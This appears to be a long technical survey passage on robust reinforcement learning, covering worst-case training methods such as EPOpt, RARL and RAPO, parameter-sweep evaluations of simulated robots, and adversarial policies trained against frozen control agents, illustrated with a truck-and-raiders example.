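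Iyengar derives ε from the number of recorded transitions, $n$, so that the set contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, ε is about $1.92/n$. If raiders ambushed two of 100 recorded trips, the set allows $p$ to be as high as 0.053. Route A then has a worst-case value of 4.2, so the truck takes route B. After about 350 trips with the same 2% rate, the upper limit falls to 0.036 and route A becomes the robust choice. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, which is unreliable with only two ambushes. A more exact interval for the original 100 trips reaches about 0.07.

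Searching the whole set for the worst probabilities turns out to require a search over only one number, η:

$$\min_{D(P\|\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E_{\hat P}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

The right-hand side is the dual of the left. The worst $P$ multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-\eta V(s')}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which moves probability towards outcomes with low returns. For the 100 recorded trips, η is about 0.0092, which multiplies the odds of an ambush by about 2.7 and raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.053. The dual needs only an average over the nominal dynamics, which a simulator can estimate by sampling.

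### EPOpt, RARL and RAPO

Exact methods need a table of all the states, which is impossible to write down for a walking robot, so practical algorithms approximate the worst case with neural networks and samples.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a small change to domain randomisation. It draws many parameter settings, runs the policy in them, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction of the results, such as the worst tenth. Using all the results would be ordinary domain randomisation, and reducing the fraction approaches worst-case training. With $p$ drawn uniformly from [0, 0.05], the truck switches from route A to route B when the fraction falls below about 55%. If the designer judges each setting by a single trip, bad luck can mislead the selection, because an ambush at $p=0.01$ looks exactly as bad as one at $p=0.05$.

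Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network to disturb the agent, for example by pushing a robot's feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between the two networks, updating one while the other stays fixed. Morimoto and Doya's "disturber" works on the same principle. The designer limits the size of the disturbances, and this limit replaces an explicit uncertainty set.

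RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimisation), the method that Kim and Sreenath propose, has two parts. The first makes the critic pessimistic by putting the KL dual into its training target. For each state and action, RAPO samples $m$ possible next states, looks up their predicted returns $V_1,\dots,V_m$, and trains the critic towards

$$y=r+\gamma\left(-\frac1\eta\ln\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\eta V_i}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right)$$

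Solving for the best η at every step would be slow, so a small network called AdvNet learns to predict it. Using the lowest of the $m$ returns would be simpler but too pessimistic, because it puts all the probability on one sampled state. The resulting divergence, $\ln m$, usually exceeds the budget.

The second part of RAPO works on a collection of simulators with different masses, frictions and other parameters. It gives simulator $k$ a weight

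$$w_k\propto\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight and $h_k$ is the average return that the critic predicts after one step in it. Simulators in which the policy does badly therefore gain weight, and a second KL budget determines β. Suppose the truck trains in a simulator with quiet raiders ($p=0.02$) 95% of the time and one with active raiders ($p=0.2$) 5% of the time. Route A averages 6.8, so ordinary training picks it. Reweighting with β = 0.05 raises the share of active raiders to about 12%, which lowers route A's average to 5.3 and makes route B the better choice.

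Kim and Sreenath also show that, for a given policy, the gap between the nominal and the guaranteed return grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Quadrupling the budget $\varepsilon$ therefore at most doubles the bound on this gap.

### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy methods, such as SAC, gain some robustness without modelling an adversary. They encourage the agent to act randomly by adding α times the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, to the reward. The entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when the policy chooses each of $n$ actions with equal probability. In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine proved that maximizing this combined reward also solves some robust reinforcement learning problems.

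A single decision is enough to see the connection. Suppose an opponent knows the policy's probabilities and subtracts $c(a)$ from the reward of each action, where a negative $c(a)$ is an increase. Its power is limited because the average of $e^{c(a)/\alpha}$ over the $n$ actions may not exceed 1. The lowest expected reward it can force is

$$\inf_c\sum_a\pi(a)\left[r(a)-c(a)\right]=\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)-\alpha\ln n$$

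Since $\alpha\ln n$ is a constant, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises the reward it can guarantee against this opponent.

With $p$ fixed at 0.02 and α at 10, for example, the opponent can take up to 6.9 points from a route the truck always uses. Always taking route A, worth 7.8, guarantees only 0.9. Taking it 54% of the time guarantees 6.9, because the opponent can't take 6.9 points from both routes at once.

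Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* establishes this protection only for certain disturbances. The entropy bonus determines which ones, and they need not match the range of friction or mass that worries the designer. For changes in the dynamics, the result gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return and requires a modified reward. A designer who removes the policy's randomness after training also loses the protection in the formula, since a deterministic policy has no entropy.

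### How much caution costs

Worst-case policies can perform poorly when nothing goes wrong. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The best policy for the nominal dynamics follows the edge despite a small chance of falling, while the best policy for the worst dynamics takes a longer route away from the edge.

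Caution loses less reward when the safer option is nearly as good as the risky one. If route B gave 7.7 points, avoiding route A at $p=0.02$ would lose only 0.1 points. A medical simulation suggests that caution can sacrifice almost no performance in a much larger task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to decide each month whether to give a simulated prostate cancer patient a drug. Pausing the drug can help because drug-sensitive cells compete with resistant ones and slow their growth. The existing rule stops treatment when a blood marker falls below half its original value and resumes it when the marker returns to its original value. In the simulator, patients went an average of 29.6 months without progression under this rule and 50.4 months under a policy trained on the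 nominal parameters.

Xie and colleagues then trained a robust policy against an opponent that could change the strength of the competition and the growth rates. The robust policy did nearly as well as the nominal policy when the parameters were correct, and much better when they shifted. They tested the policies in simulation. The nominal parameters came from an earlier study, which fitted them to the records of only 32 patients.

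When caution lowers performance too much, one remedy is to limit how many things can go wrong at once. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model, in which the dynamics or rewards may differ from their nominal values in only a limited number of states. This excludes scenarios in which every state goes wrong. But the limit also means that what can change in one state depends on what changes in others, and computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward at the end of an episode may change.

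Minimax regret changes the objective instead. Regret is another name for a policy's shortfall from the best policy for the actual conditions, and the aim is to keep its largest possible value low:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\xi\left[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

When $p$ ranges over [0, 0.05], route A's largest regret is 1.5, at $p=0.05$, and route B's is 4, at $p=0$. A is therefore the minimax-regret choice, whereas worst-case training chose B. Taking A 73% of the time and B otherwise keeps the regret to at most 1.1. On [0, 0.2], route A's largest regret rises to 18, and B becomes the minimax-regret choice.

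Regret also ignores conditions in which no policy can do well. If a flood closes both roads, every policy does equally badly and has zero regret. Under a worst-case objective, the flood could determine every policy's score and hide the differences between policies. However, calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return under every condition. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, credit Ahmed and colleagues (2017) with applying minimax regret to sets of models with a fixed number of steps, and point out that planning for several models at once is NP-hard.

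A further option is to keep several policies and shift between them during use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, do this for attacks on an agent's observations. Before each episode their method draws one policy at random, and afterwards it raises the probability of those that have earned high rewards. With $K$ policies and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, its average loss per episode, compared with the best single policy in the set, is at most

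$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

after $T$ episodes. With five policies and 10,000 episodes, this is about 6% of the largest possible return. After 100 episodes it is 57%, so the guarantee is of little use to an agent that has to adapt quickly. The set also has to contain a good response to the attack, and Liu and colleagues prove that some tasks need a large set.

### Training that goes round in circles

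Training two networks against each other may never settle. In the ambush game, if the truck always takes route A, the raiders learn to wait there. The truck then learns to take route B, the raiders follow, and the cycle repeats. Neither side is guaranteed to find the 49% mixture, and stopping training at an arbitrary moment may leave the truck with a predictable route. Kim and Sreenath describe oscillation and narrow protection as common problems with trained adversaries.

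EWoK, a method from Wang and colleagues, doesn't need a second network. It draws several possible next states from the nominal simulator and continues from one of them, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\kappa}$, where $V(s')$ is the predicted return from state $s'$. States with low predicted returns therefore come up more often, and a smaller $\kappa$ makes the training harsher. Any ordinary algorithm can learn from the resulting episodes. The method needs a simulator with some randomness, since a deterministic one returns the same next state every time.

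RAPO also replaces the trained opponent with a formula, but its weights can still cause oscillation. When the truck in the two-simulator example switches to route B, it earns 6 in both simulators, so the weights return to 95% and 5% and route A looks better again. Kim and Sreenath use moving averages of the simulators' scores and sometimes penalise rapid changes in the weights, which should dampen these cycles.

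### Choosing the adversary's strength

A policy learns little from an adversary that is too weak and may learn nothing from one that is too strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, an agent can recover even if an attacker hides almost everything it sees, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. If there is another route, the agent usefully learns to take it. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent never gets any reward to learn from.

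They therefore adjust the attack to the state. An attack is α-reward-preserving (this α is unrelated to the entropy bonus) if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve

$$Q_{\mathrm{attack}}\ \ge\ Q_{\mathrm{worst}}+\alpha\left(Q_{\mathrm{nominal}}-Q_{\mathrm{worst}}\right)$$

for every state and action. Each $Q$ is the return of the best policy for its conditions: under this attack, under the strongest attack and under no attack. If the agent could earn 10 without an attack and nothing under the strongest one, α = 0.3 means that the attack must leave at least 3 within reach.

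The value of α also sets the balance between nominal and worst-case returns. If the attack does as much damage as the rule allows, route A is worth $7.8\alpha+4.5(1-\alpha)$, from its values at $p=0.02$ and $p=0.05$. The truck then takes route B if α is below 0.45 and route A if it is above.

In large tasks nobody knows these best returns, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to estimate the effect of attacks of different strengths and use its predictions to choose the strength. The method still depends on a sensible uncertainty set. If the strongest attack wipes out the reward everywhere, preserving a fixed share of the reward leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An agent trained this way may learn to recover from disturbances on the narrow bridge, but the training does not favor choosing a wider one.

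### Threats outside the set

Worst-case training can make a policy more vulnerable to a threat the designer left out. The truck trained for ambushes on route A always takes route B, so raiders on route B can predict where it will go.

Enlarging a KL set does not help if the nominal simulator never produces the missing event. The divergence is infinite whenever $P$ gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $\hat P$, so if the simulator has no ambushes on route B, no finite budget allows one there. A deterministic simulator, such as the pendulum's, gives every next state but one zero probability, so its KL set contains only the simulator itself. RAPO's collection of simulators avoids this problem for the parameters it varies. Other methods use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states and so allows outcomes close to the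 nominal one.

Designers can use data to decide how large the set should be. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and optimise the worst case within it. The policy's actual return then matches or exceeds its calculated worst case with at least that confidence. But this guarantee applies only to the system that produced the data. If raiders have never visited route B, the records contain no ambushes there, and the designer has to add that possibility from other knowledge or look for it by training an attacker against the finished policy.

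## Simulator experiments that change the parameters after training

Mathematical bounds give the most return a policy could lose when conditions change, but they rarely predict how much a particular policy will lose. To measure that loss, researchers train a policy in a simulator, stop its learning, and run it again with altered parameters. A simulator lets them change a robot's mass and nothing else, which is almost impossible with a real machine.

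### The parameter sweep

A parameter sweep varies one parameter at a time. If the nominal parameters are $\xi_{0,1},\dots,\xi_{0,d}$, a sweep of parameter $i$ records

$$S_i(\alpha)=J\left(\hat\pi,\ (\xi_{0,1},\dots,\alpha\,\xi_{0,i},\dots,\xi_{0,d})\right)$$

for a series of multipliers α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary training-condition score. Settings inside the range that the policy met in training are called in-distribution, and settings beyond it out-of-distribution. Two training runs can produce quite different policies, so experimenters usually train several from different random seeds and average their scores.

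For the truck trained at an ambush chance of $p=0.02$, a sweep of $p$ gives these returns per trip.

| $p$ | Trained policy (route A) | Best policy for this $p$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.2 | −12 | 6 | 18 |

Most published sweeps plot only the column for the trained policy. Calculating the shortfall would require training a separate policy for each setting, which multiplies the amount of training. Most experimenters instead test policies from several training methods on the same sweep and compare their curves. This shows that a better policy exists, but not how good the best possible policy would be.

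Packer and colleagues count successes instead of adding up rewards. Their simulated walkers succeed if they cover 20 metres, and their pole-balancing agent succeeds if it lasts 195 steps. A heavier torso changes how much energy a walker uses, and so changes its reward, even if it walks just as far. Success rates avoid this problem, but they can miss a decline in performance that is too small to cause failure. Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional controller in *SmallSatSim*, a simulator for small spacecraft. The controller had to finish within 25 centimetres of a target. It still succeeded in all 100 trials when its thrust was capped, but its median error rose from 7.4 to 11.9 centimetres.

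### Varied seeds and varied dynamics

Two studies from 2018 established much of the method. The first, by Zhang and colleagues, varied the number of training seeds. Different seeds gave different starting states and sometimes different goals, but the same dynamics. Five seeds were enough for the ball-throwing task Thrower. But when they replaced its single goal with five randomly placed boxes and told the agent which one was the target, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 seeds. A gap also remained after training on 10,000 seeds in a task where the agent uncovers a handwritten digit piece by piece and names it. How much variety an agent needs evidently depends on the task.

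The benefit of varied training also depends on what is varied. On Thrower, going from 2 training seeds to 10 improved the return from −74.4 to −52.7 when observations were accurate, but slightly worsened it, from −100.0 to −103.0, when observations were noisy (variance 0.2). Unusual starting states affected the 10-seed policies much less than noise did. Multiplying the starting state by 20 lowered their return only from −53.7 to −56.7. Training on varied starting states had presumably prepared the policies for unfamiliar ones, but had done little to prepare them for noisy observations.

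Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to predict the next state and reward as a second task. With few seeds, the agent generalised worse, although learning the dynamics explicitly might be expected to help. A gap appeared on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, and the gap on Thrower grew.

Packer and colleagues varied the dynamics of six standard control tasks, each with a default, a random and an extreme version. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the default motor power is 0.90. The random version draws it from 0.70 to 1.10, and the extreme version from 0.50 to 0.70 or from 1.10 to 1.30. Torso density and friction vary in the same way. In the extreme version, every parameter lies outside its random range at once, which is a harsher test than varying one parameter.

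They trained each algorithm on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested the result on all three, usually for 1,000 episodes. They tuned the training settings separately for each case, using only the version on which the agent trained. Over five repetitions, this came to 49,410 experiments. They then reduced the nine success rates to three numbers. "Default" means training and testing at the default parameters, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean

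$$\sqrt[3]{s_{DR}\;s_{DE}\;s_{RE}}$$

where $s_{DR}$ is the success rate after training on the default version and testing on the random one, and $E$ stands for the extreme version. A complete failure in any of the three makes the whole figure zero.

The table gives average success rates in per cent. A2C is another common algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic. EPOpt trains on the worst episodes, and RL² uses a network with memory to adapt during use. Packer and colleagues added each of these two methods to both A2C and PPO. The policies in the first four rows use networks without memory.

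| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

They concluded that plain algorithms trained on varied parameters, a technique called domain randomisation, generalise better than methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt with PPO was the exception, since it outscored plain PPO in every column of the results table.

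### What the averages conceal

Much of EPOpt's advantage over PPO comes from one task, Pendulum. Plain PPO never learned to keep the pendulum upright at the default parameters and scored zero both there and in extrapolation, while EPOpt scored 100 and 55. Leaving Pendulum out raises PPO's average extrapolation score from 48 to 58 and EPOpt's from 59 to 60, which cuts EPOpt's lead from 11 points to 2. EPOpt still interpolates better on the remaining five tasks, scoring 87 to PPO's 78, mainly because it scored twice as high as PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

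The low scores in the table mostly reflect poor training. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in 2% of episodes at the default parameters, so it had almost no skill to carry over to new ones. RL² also had trouble learning, and on average it did worse when its memory covered more episodes, which gave it more opportunity to adapt. With A2C, its default score was 67 when its memory covered one episode at a time, 46 when it covered two, and 41 when it covered five. The one-episode version differs from ordinary A2C with memory, which scored 81, only in receiving the last action, the last reward and a signal that an episode has ended. Packer and colleagues infer that the network failed to use this extra information. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well an adaptive policy would generalise if training had succeeded.

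The extrapolation figure is also hard to interpret because it averages two results from policies trained at the default parameters with one from policies trained on the random version. A method could raise the figure by making randomised training more effective or by making fixed-parameter policies less fragile, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

These experiments do not show how fragile policies typically are. Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that a policy trained at the default parameters would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The comparison between algorithms is still fair because all of them were tested on the same ranges, but the size of the drop in performance partly depends on the ranges chosen.

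Extreme parameter values are not necessarily difficult, and the ranges chosen for MountainCar did not make extrapolation harder than interpolation. The agent has to push a car to the top of a hill within 110 steps, and PPO scored 84 at interpolation but 90 at extrapolation. This happened because much of the extreme version combined a strong push with a light car. A map of the rewards showed that even a policy trained at the default parameters could get such a car up the hill quickly.

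### Larger sweeps and newer methods

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested policies trained with D4PG, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies, on four tasks, changing one parameter at a time. The parameters included the length of a pole, the damping of a joint and the thigh length of a walker. In many cases the policy failed completely.

They also varied the parameters during training. For the pole task, they widened the range of pole lengths in four stages, from 0.9–1.1 to 0.3–3.0, with a default of 1.0. Wider ranges slowed learning on every task. One version drew a new parameter value for each episode. In another, the value rose gradually from episode to episode and then jumped back, like a machine that wears out until someone repairs it. The gradual version gives an agent a chance to keep up only if it continues to learn, which a frozen policy does not.

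Kim and Sreenath ran larger sweeps in 2026 to test RAPO, their own worst-case method. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, they varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1. They treated values from 0.8 to 1.2 as in-distribution. They trained five policies per method, and all methods used the same number of simulated episodes and the same network size, although RAPO needed more computation per step.

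Inside the 0.8–1.2 band, RAPO scored about as well as plain PPO. Outside it, plain PPO's return collapsed, randomised PPO's declined more slowly, and RAPO's fell only a little, even at the ends of the sweep. RARL, which trains an opponent alongside the policy, was unstable, and EPOpt was overly conservative. Kim and Sreenath report the same order on three more simulated robots, with RAPO first, randomised PPO second and plain PPO last.

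The return was higher at half the nominal inertia than at 0.6 times nominal, even though half is further from the training conditions. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to RAPO training more on simulators in which the policy does badly. Increasing friction above its nominal value did not change the frictional force in this simulator, so that half of the friction curve is flat for every method and is not evidence of robustness.

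Kim and Sreenath removed RAPO's two parts in turn to see which mattered. Returns fell at both ends of the sweep without the reweighting of simulators. They also fell without AdvNet, the network that sets how pessimistic the critic should be. That variant still calculated the degree of pessimism, using a numerical search that stopped after a fixed number of steps. The comparison therefore shows that AdvNet worked better than a truncated search, but not how much a pessimistic critic contributes. Returns fell most steeply when both parts were removed, which leaves PPO on a mixture of simulators.

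The number of simulators in the mixture also affected performance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the normalised return rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16, then levelled off at 0.61 with 32. On Hopper, it rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 over the same range.

Kim and Sreenath also map the value of each parameter setting during training. With RAPO, the dark, low-value regions at extreme settings gradually brighten. However, each value is the reward for one step in the altered simulator plus the critic's prediction of later reward. A critic that overestimates later reward would also produce a bright map, so the sweeps are better evidence because they measure the return the policy actually collects.

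### The drone with a hanging load

In a second experiment, Kim and Sreenath simulated a four-rotor drone carrying a load on a flexible cable along a looping path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to half a metre long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, almost twice as much as the 0.28 kg drone. The cable was a metre long, and the ranges for random forces and twists were doubled.

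A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or had a position error of more than a metre. The errors below are typical distances in centimetres between the load and its intended path.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test | Error in training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Randomised PPO | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
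| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors in the harder test cover only the flights that did not crash, so they make the methods that crashed most look better than they were. PPO's error of 18.2 centimetres comes from the 60% of flights it completed.

According to the paper, the crash rates come from 20 flights per method. Rates from 20 flights must be multiples of 5%, so the figures of 12% and 16% cannot be right as described, and Kim and Sreenath do not explain them. Even if the figures are accurate, 20 flights are too few to separate the better methods. A policy with a true crash rate of 12% would complete 20 flights without a crash with probability $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. A policy with a true crash rate of 40% would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts. The results are therefore convincing evidence of an advantage over plain PPO but only suggest one over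 randomised PPO.

Randomised PPO still crashed less often than EPOpt and RARL, which fits Packer and colleagues' 2018 conclusion that simple randomisation is hard to beat. RAPO is the only specialised method that clearly did better across the tests, but its designers ran those tests and chose the parameter ranges, the tasks and the settings of the rival methods. Independent researchers need to repeat the result.

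### Two tests of randomisation that disagree

Two further studies from 2026 compare training with and without randomisation, and they appear to disagree about how much it helps. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used *GzDRL*, a system for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, to train two policies for a drone balancing an upright pendulum. They trained one with fixed parameters. For the other, they multiplied the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times each by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. On 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored 440 and the randomised policy scored 643.

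The spreads were large, at 176 and 232 points. If these are standard deviations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the randomised policy beats the fixed policy in about three out of four randomly chosen pairs of episodes. The averages over 1,000 episodes are precise to within a few points, so luck in the test episodes cannot explain a difference of 203. Luck in training might explain part of it. On an easier hovering task, Haridevan and colleagues found that five runs with the same seed gave identical policies, but the final returns from five different seeds had a standard deviation of 7%. They do not say how many policies they compared on the pendulum task.

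A more serious problem is that the fixed-parameter policy did not get worse when the parameters changed. It scored 428 during training and 440 on the altered parameters, while the randomised policy scored 398 and 643. Training scores are a poor baseline, however, because they usually include exploratory actions, which may have lowered both policies' scores. Testing both policies at the nominal parameters would show whether randomisation made the policy more robust or simply better at the task. The second is plausible because Packer and colleagues sometimes found that policies trained on varied parameters outperformed policies trained on the default parameters when both were tested on the defaults.

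In *SmallSatSim*, by contrast, randomisation made no difference to PPO. Schwartz and colleagues trained five policies with PPO and five with SAC under nominal conditions, and another five of each with randomised thrusters and outside disturbances. They then tested each policy on 100 episodes with varied starting states, 100 with altered thrust, 100 with disturbances and 100 with all of these combined. Every PPO policy succeeded in every episode, with or without randomisation. Randomisation did help SAC, most of all under the combined changes, where it raised the success rate over 500 episodes from 88.0% to 96.6%.

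The two studies are compatible. When PPO trained on nominal conditions already succeeds in every episode, randomisation cannot raise its success rate, and a pass-or-fail measure would not show any improvement in accuracy or fuel use. In Haridevan and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward could still rise. The tasks also differ, because a pendulum on a drone falls if a correction comes slightly late, whereas a spacecraft drifting in microgravity usually has time for another attempt. A designer deciding whether to randomise therefore learns more by testing a fixed-parameter policy on their own task than by averaging results from other tasks.

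### What makes a task fragile

Some robots are more sensitive to parameter changes than others. Kim and Sreenath found Hopper the most sensitive of their four robots, while the methods' results were closer together on Ant. In Packer and colleagues' tests, PPO's success rate on Hopper fell from 86% at the default parameters to 40% at interpolation and 10% at extrapolation. Hopper has only one leg, so it has no other foot to catch it after a bad landing, which probably explains part of the difference. But having to balance constantly does not always make a policy fragile. On CartPole, also a balancing task, PPO scored 100% at interpolation and 86% at extrapolation.

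Another factor is how much spare force the machine has for correcting errors. Schwartz and colleagues show this with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the spacecraft. When one thruster stopped working, the controller still succeeded in all 100 trials. When a thruster jammed at full power, it succeeded in only 45, and the median control effort tripled. The other thrusters can do a dead thruster's share of the work, but they have to push against a jammed one continuously. The controller was not a trained policy, but a trained policy would face the same physical limits. As with the light car and the strong push, the direction of a change therefore matters as much as its size.

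Part of the fragility comes from how the policy learned to do the task. Packer and colleagues noticed in videos of HalfCheetah that agents trained at the default parameters ran with a fairly level body, while those trained on varied parameters leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. The second gait was slower, but it seemed to prevent falls when the motors were unexpectedly strong, and some of these agents recovered after landing on their faces. The faster gait earns more reward at the default parameters, so training there doesn't favor the safer one. The videos came from a single run, and Packer and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

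Robustness depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Under the same combined disturbances, SAC failed in 12% of attempts and PPO never failed. On Pendulum, A2C without memory scored 90% at extrapolation, while PPO without memory scored zero.

### Changes that a sweep leaves out

Sweeping one parameter at a time misses failures that occur only when two parameters change together. Suppose a drone's motors can lift 1.5 times its weight. If its weight rises by 30%, they can still lift 1.5/1.3 = 1.15 times the new weight. If instead the motors wear and lose 20% of their thrust, they can still lift 1.2 times the original weight. The drone can fly after either change alone, but after both the motors can lift only 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 times the new weight, so it cannot leave the ground.

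The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parameters. Kim and Sreenath's sweep of four parameters at 11 values each needs 41 settings, whereas testing all the combinations would need $11^4$, or 14,641. Experimenters can test a random sample of combinations instead, as Packer and colleagues did, but then it is harder to tell which change caused a failure. The cause is also hard to identify for the drone with the hanging load, because its load, cable and disturbances all changed together.

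Current methods may well be weakest when several conditions change at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined several difficulties of real systems in one environment, and two leading algorithms failed quickly even though each difficulty was mild. The algorithms were trained with those difficulties present, so the experiment does not measure how a frozen policy would cope with them.

A sweep also covers only the parameters that the simulator lets the experimenter change. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' pole-balancing task, these are the length and mass of the pole and the damping of the joint and of the slider. None of them represents a sensor that freezes at its last reading or drops out for a while. The researchers tested these two faults separately, and both lowered performance considerably, which a sweep of the four physical parameters would not have shown.

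Finally, the parameters in a sweep do not respond to the policy. In nearly all these tests they stay the same throughout an episode, and even the random gusts in the drone test do not depend on what the drone does. An opponent can choose when to attack and what to target. If a truck always takes route B, it scores 6 points however likely an ambush on route A is, but raiders on route B would reduce its score to −100.

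## Attackers trained against a fixed policy

Researchers look for weaknesses that a parameter sweep misses by freezing a trained policy (the victim) and training an opponent (the attacker) solely to make the victim fail.

### Searching for the worst opponent

Once the victim stops learning, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the next state depends on the victim's action $a$ and the attacker's action $b$, with probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. The victim picks $a$ according to its policy π, so the dynamics the attacker faces are

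$$P_{\mathrm{att}}(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The attacker can be trained with any standard algorithm, such as PPO, without knowing π, because it can play against the victim and observe the results. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that a frozen victim is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

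A fair test compares the attacker with an opponent that has the same powers but acts at random. In the ambush game, a truck that always takes route A averages −45 against raiders who pick a route at random and −100 against raiders trained to exploit it. The extra 55 points of damage come entirely from the raiders' choice of where to wait. If random raiders did as much damage, the truck would be vulnerable to raiders in general, and a simpler test would have revealed it. Kos (2017) made an early comparison of this kind in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and found that small disturbances designed to mislead a policy were about ten times as effective as random noise.

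A trained attacker can find failures that depend on a sequence of actions. Suppose a victim falls only if its opponent makes one particular choice out of five at each of ten steps. A random opponent would do this about once in ten million ($5^{10}$) episodes, and testing a range of friction or mass values might never produce the same situation. A trained attacker can find the sequence much sooner if each correct choice makes the victim a little more likely to fall.

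The result measures the worst case that the attacker discovered. The true worst case determines a policy's exploitability,

$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

where σ is the opponent's strategy and $v^*$ is the best return that any policy can guarantee. For the truck, $v^*$ is about −46, which it gets by choosing its route unpredictably, so always taking route A has an exploitability of 54. Raiders who stop training early and wait on route A on only 80% of trips hold the truck to −78, which reveals just 32 of those 54 points. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a policy is safe. A successful one doesn't show how the policy typically performs either, because most opponents may never do what the attacker does.

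### Falling over to win

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on simulated humanoid robots playing two-player sports. The games were a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling, and one in which a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could influence the victim's observations only by moving their own bodies.

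In the running game, the best attacker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of the time, so the runner could cope with most strange behaviour.

To check how the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical one. The table shows how often the blocker won.

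| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

The mask hurts the runner against a normal blocker, because the runner has to see the blocker to avoid it, but makes the runner almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, and is otherwise a far worse blocker than the normal one.

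The attack was less successful elsewhere. In sumo, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. In the penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents already won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so much of the victims' weakness there could be exposed without training an attacker. Attackers also did much worse in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this was because the victim observes only 15 numbers describing its opponent's body, instead of 24. But four legs also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the observations.

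They also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks, which was most unusual against attackers but nearly as unusual against random opponents. Random opponents almost never beat the runner, so unfamiliar observations alone don't explain its falls. The attacker had learned to cause the particular unfamiliar observations that led to bad actions.

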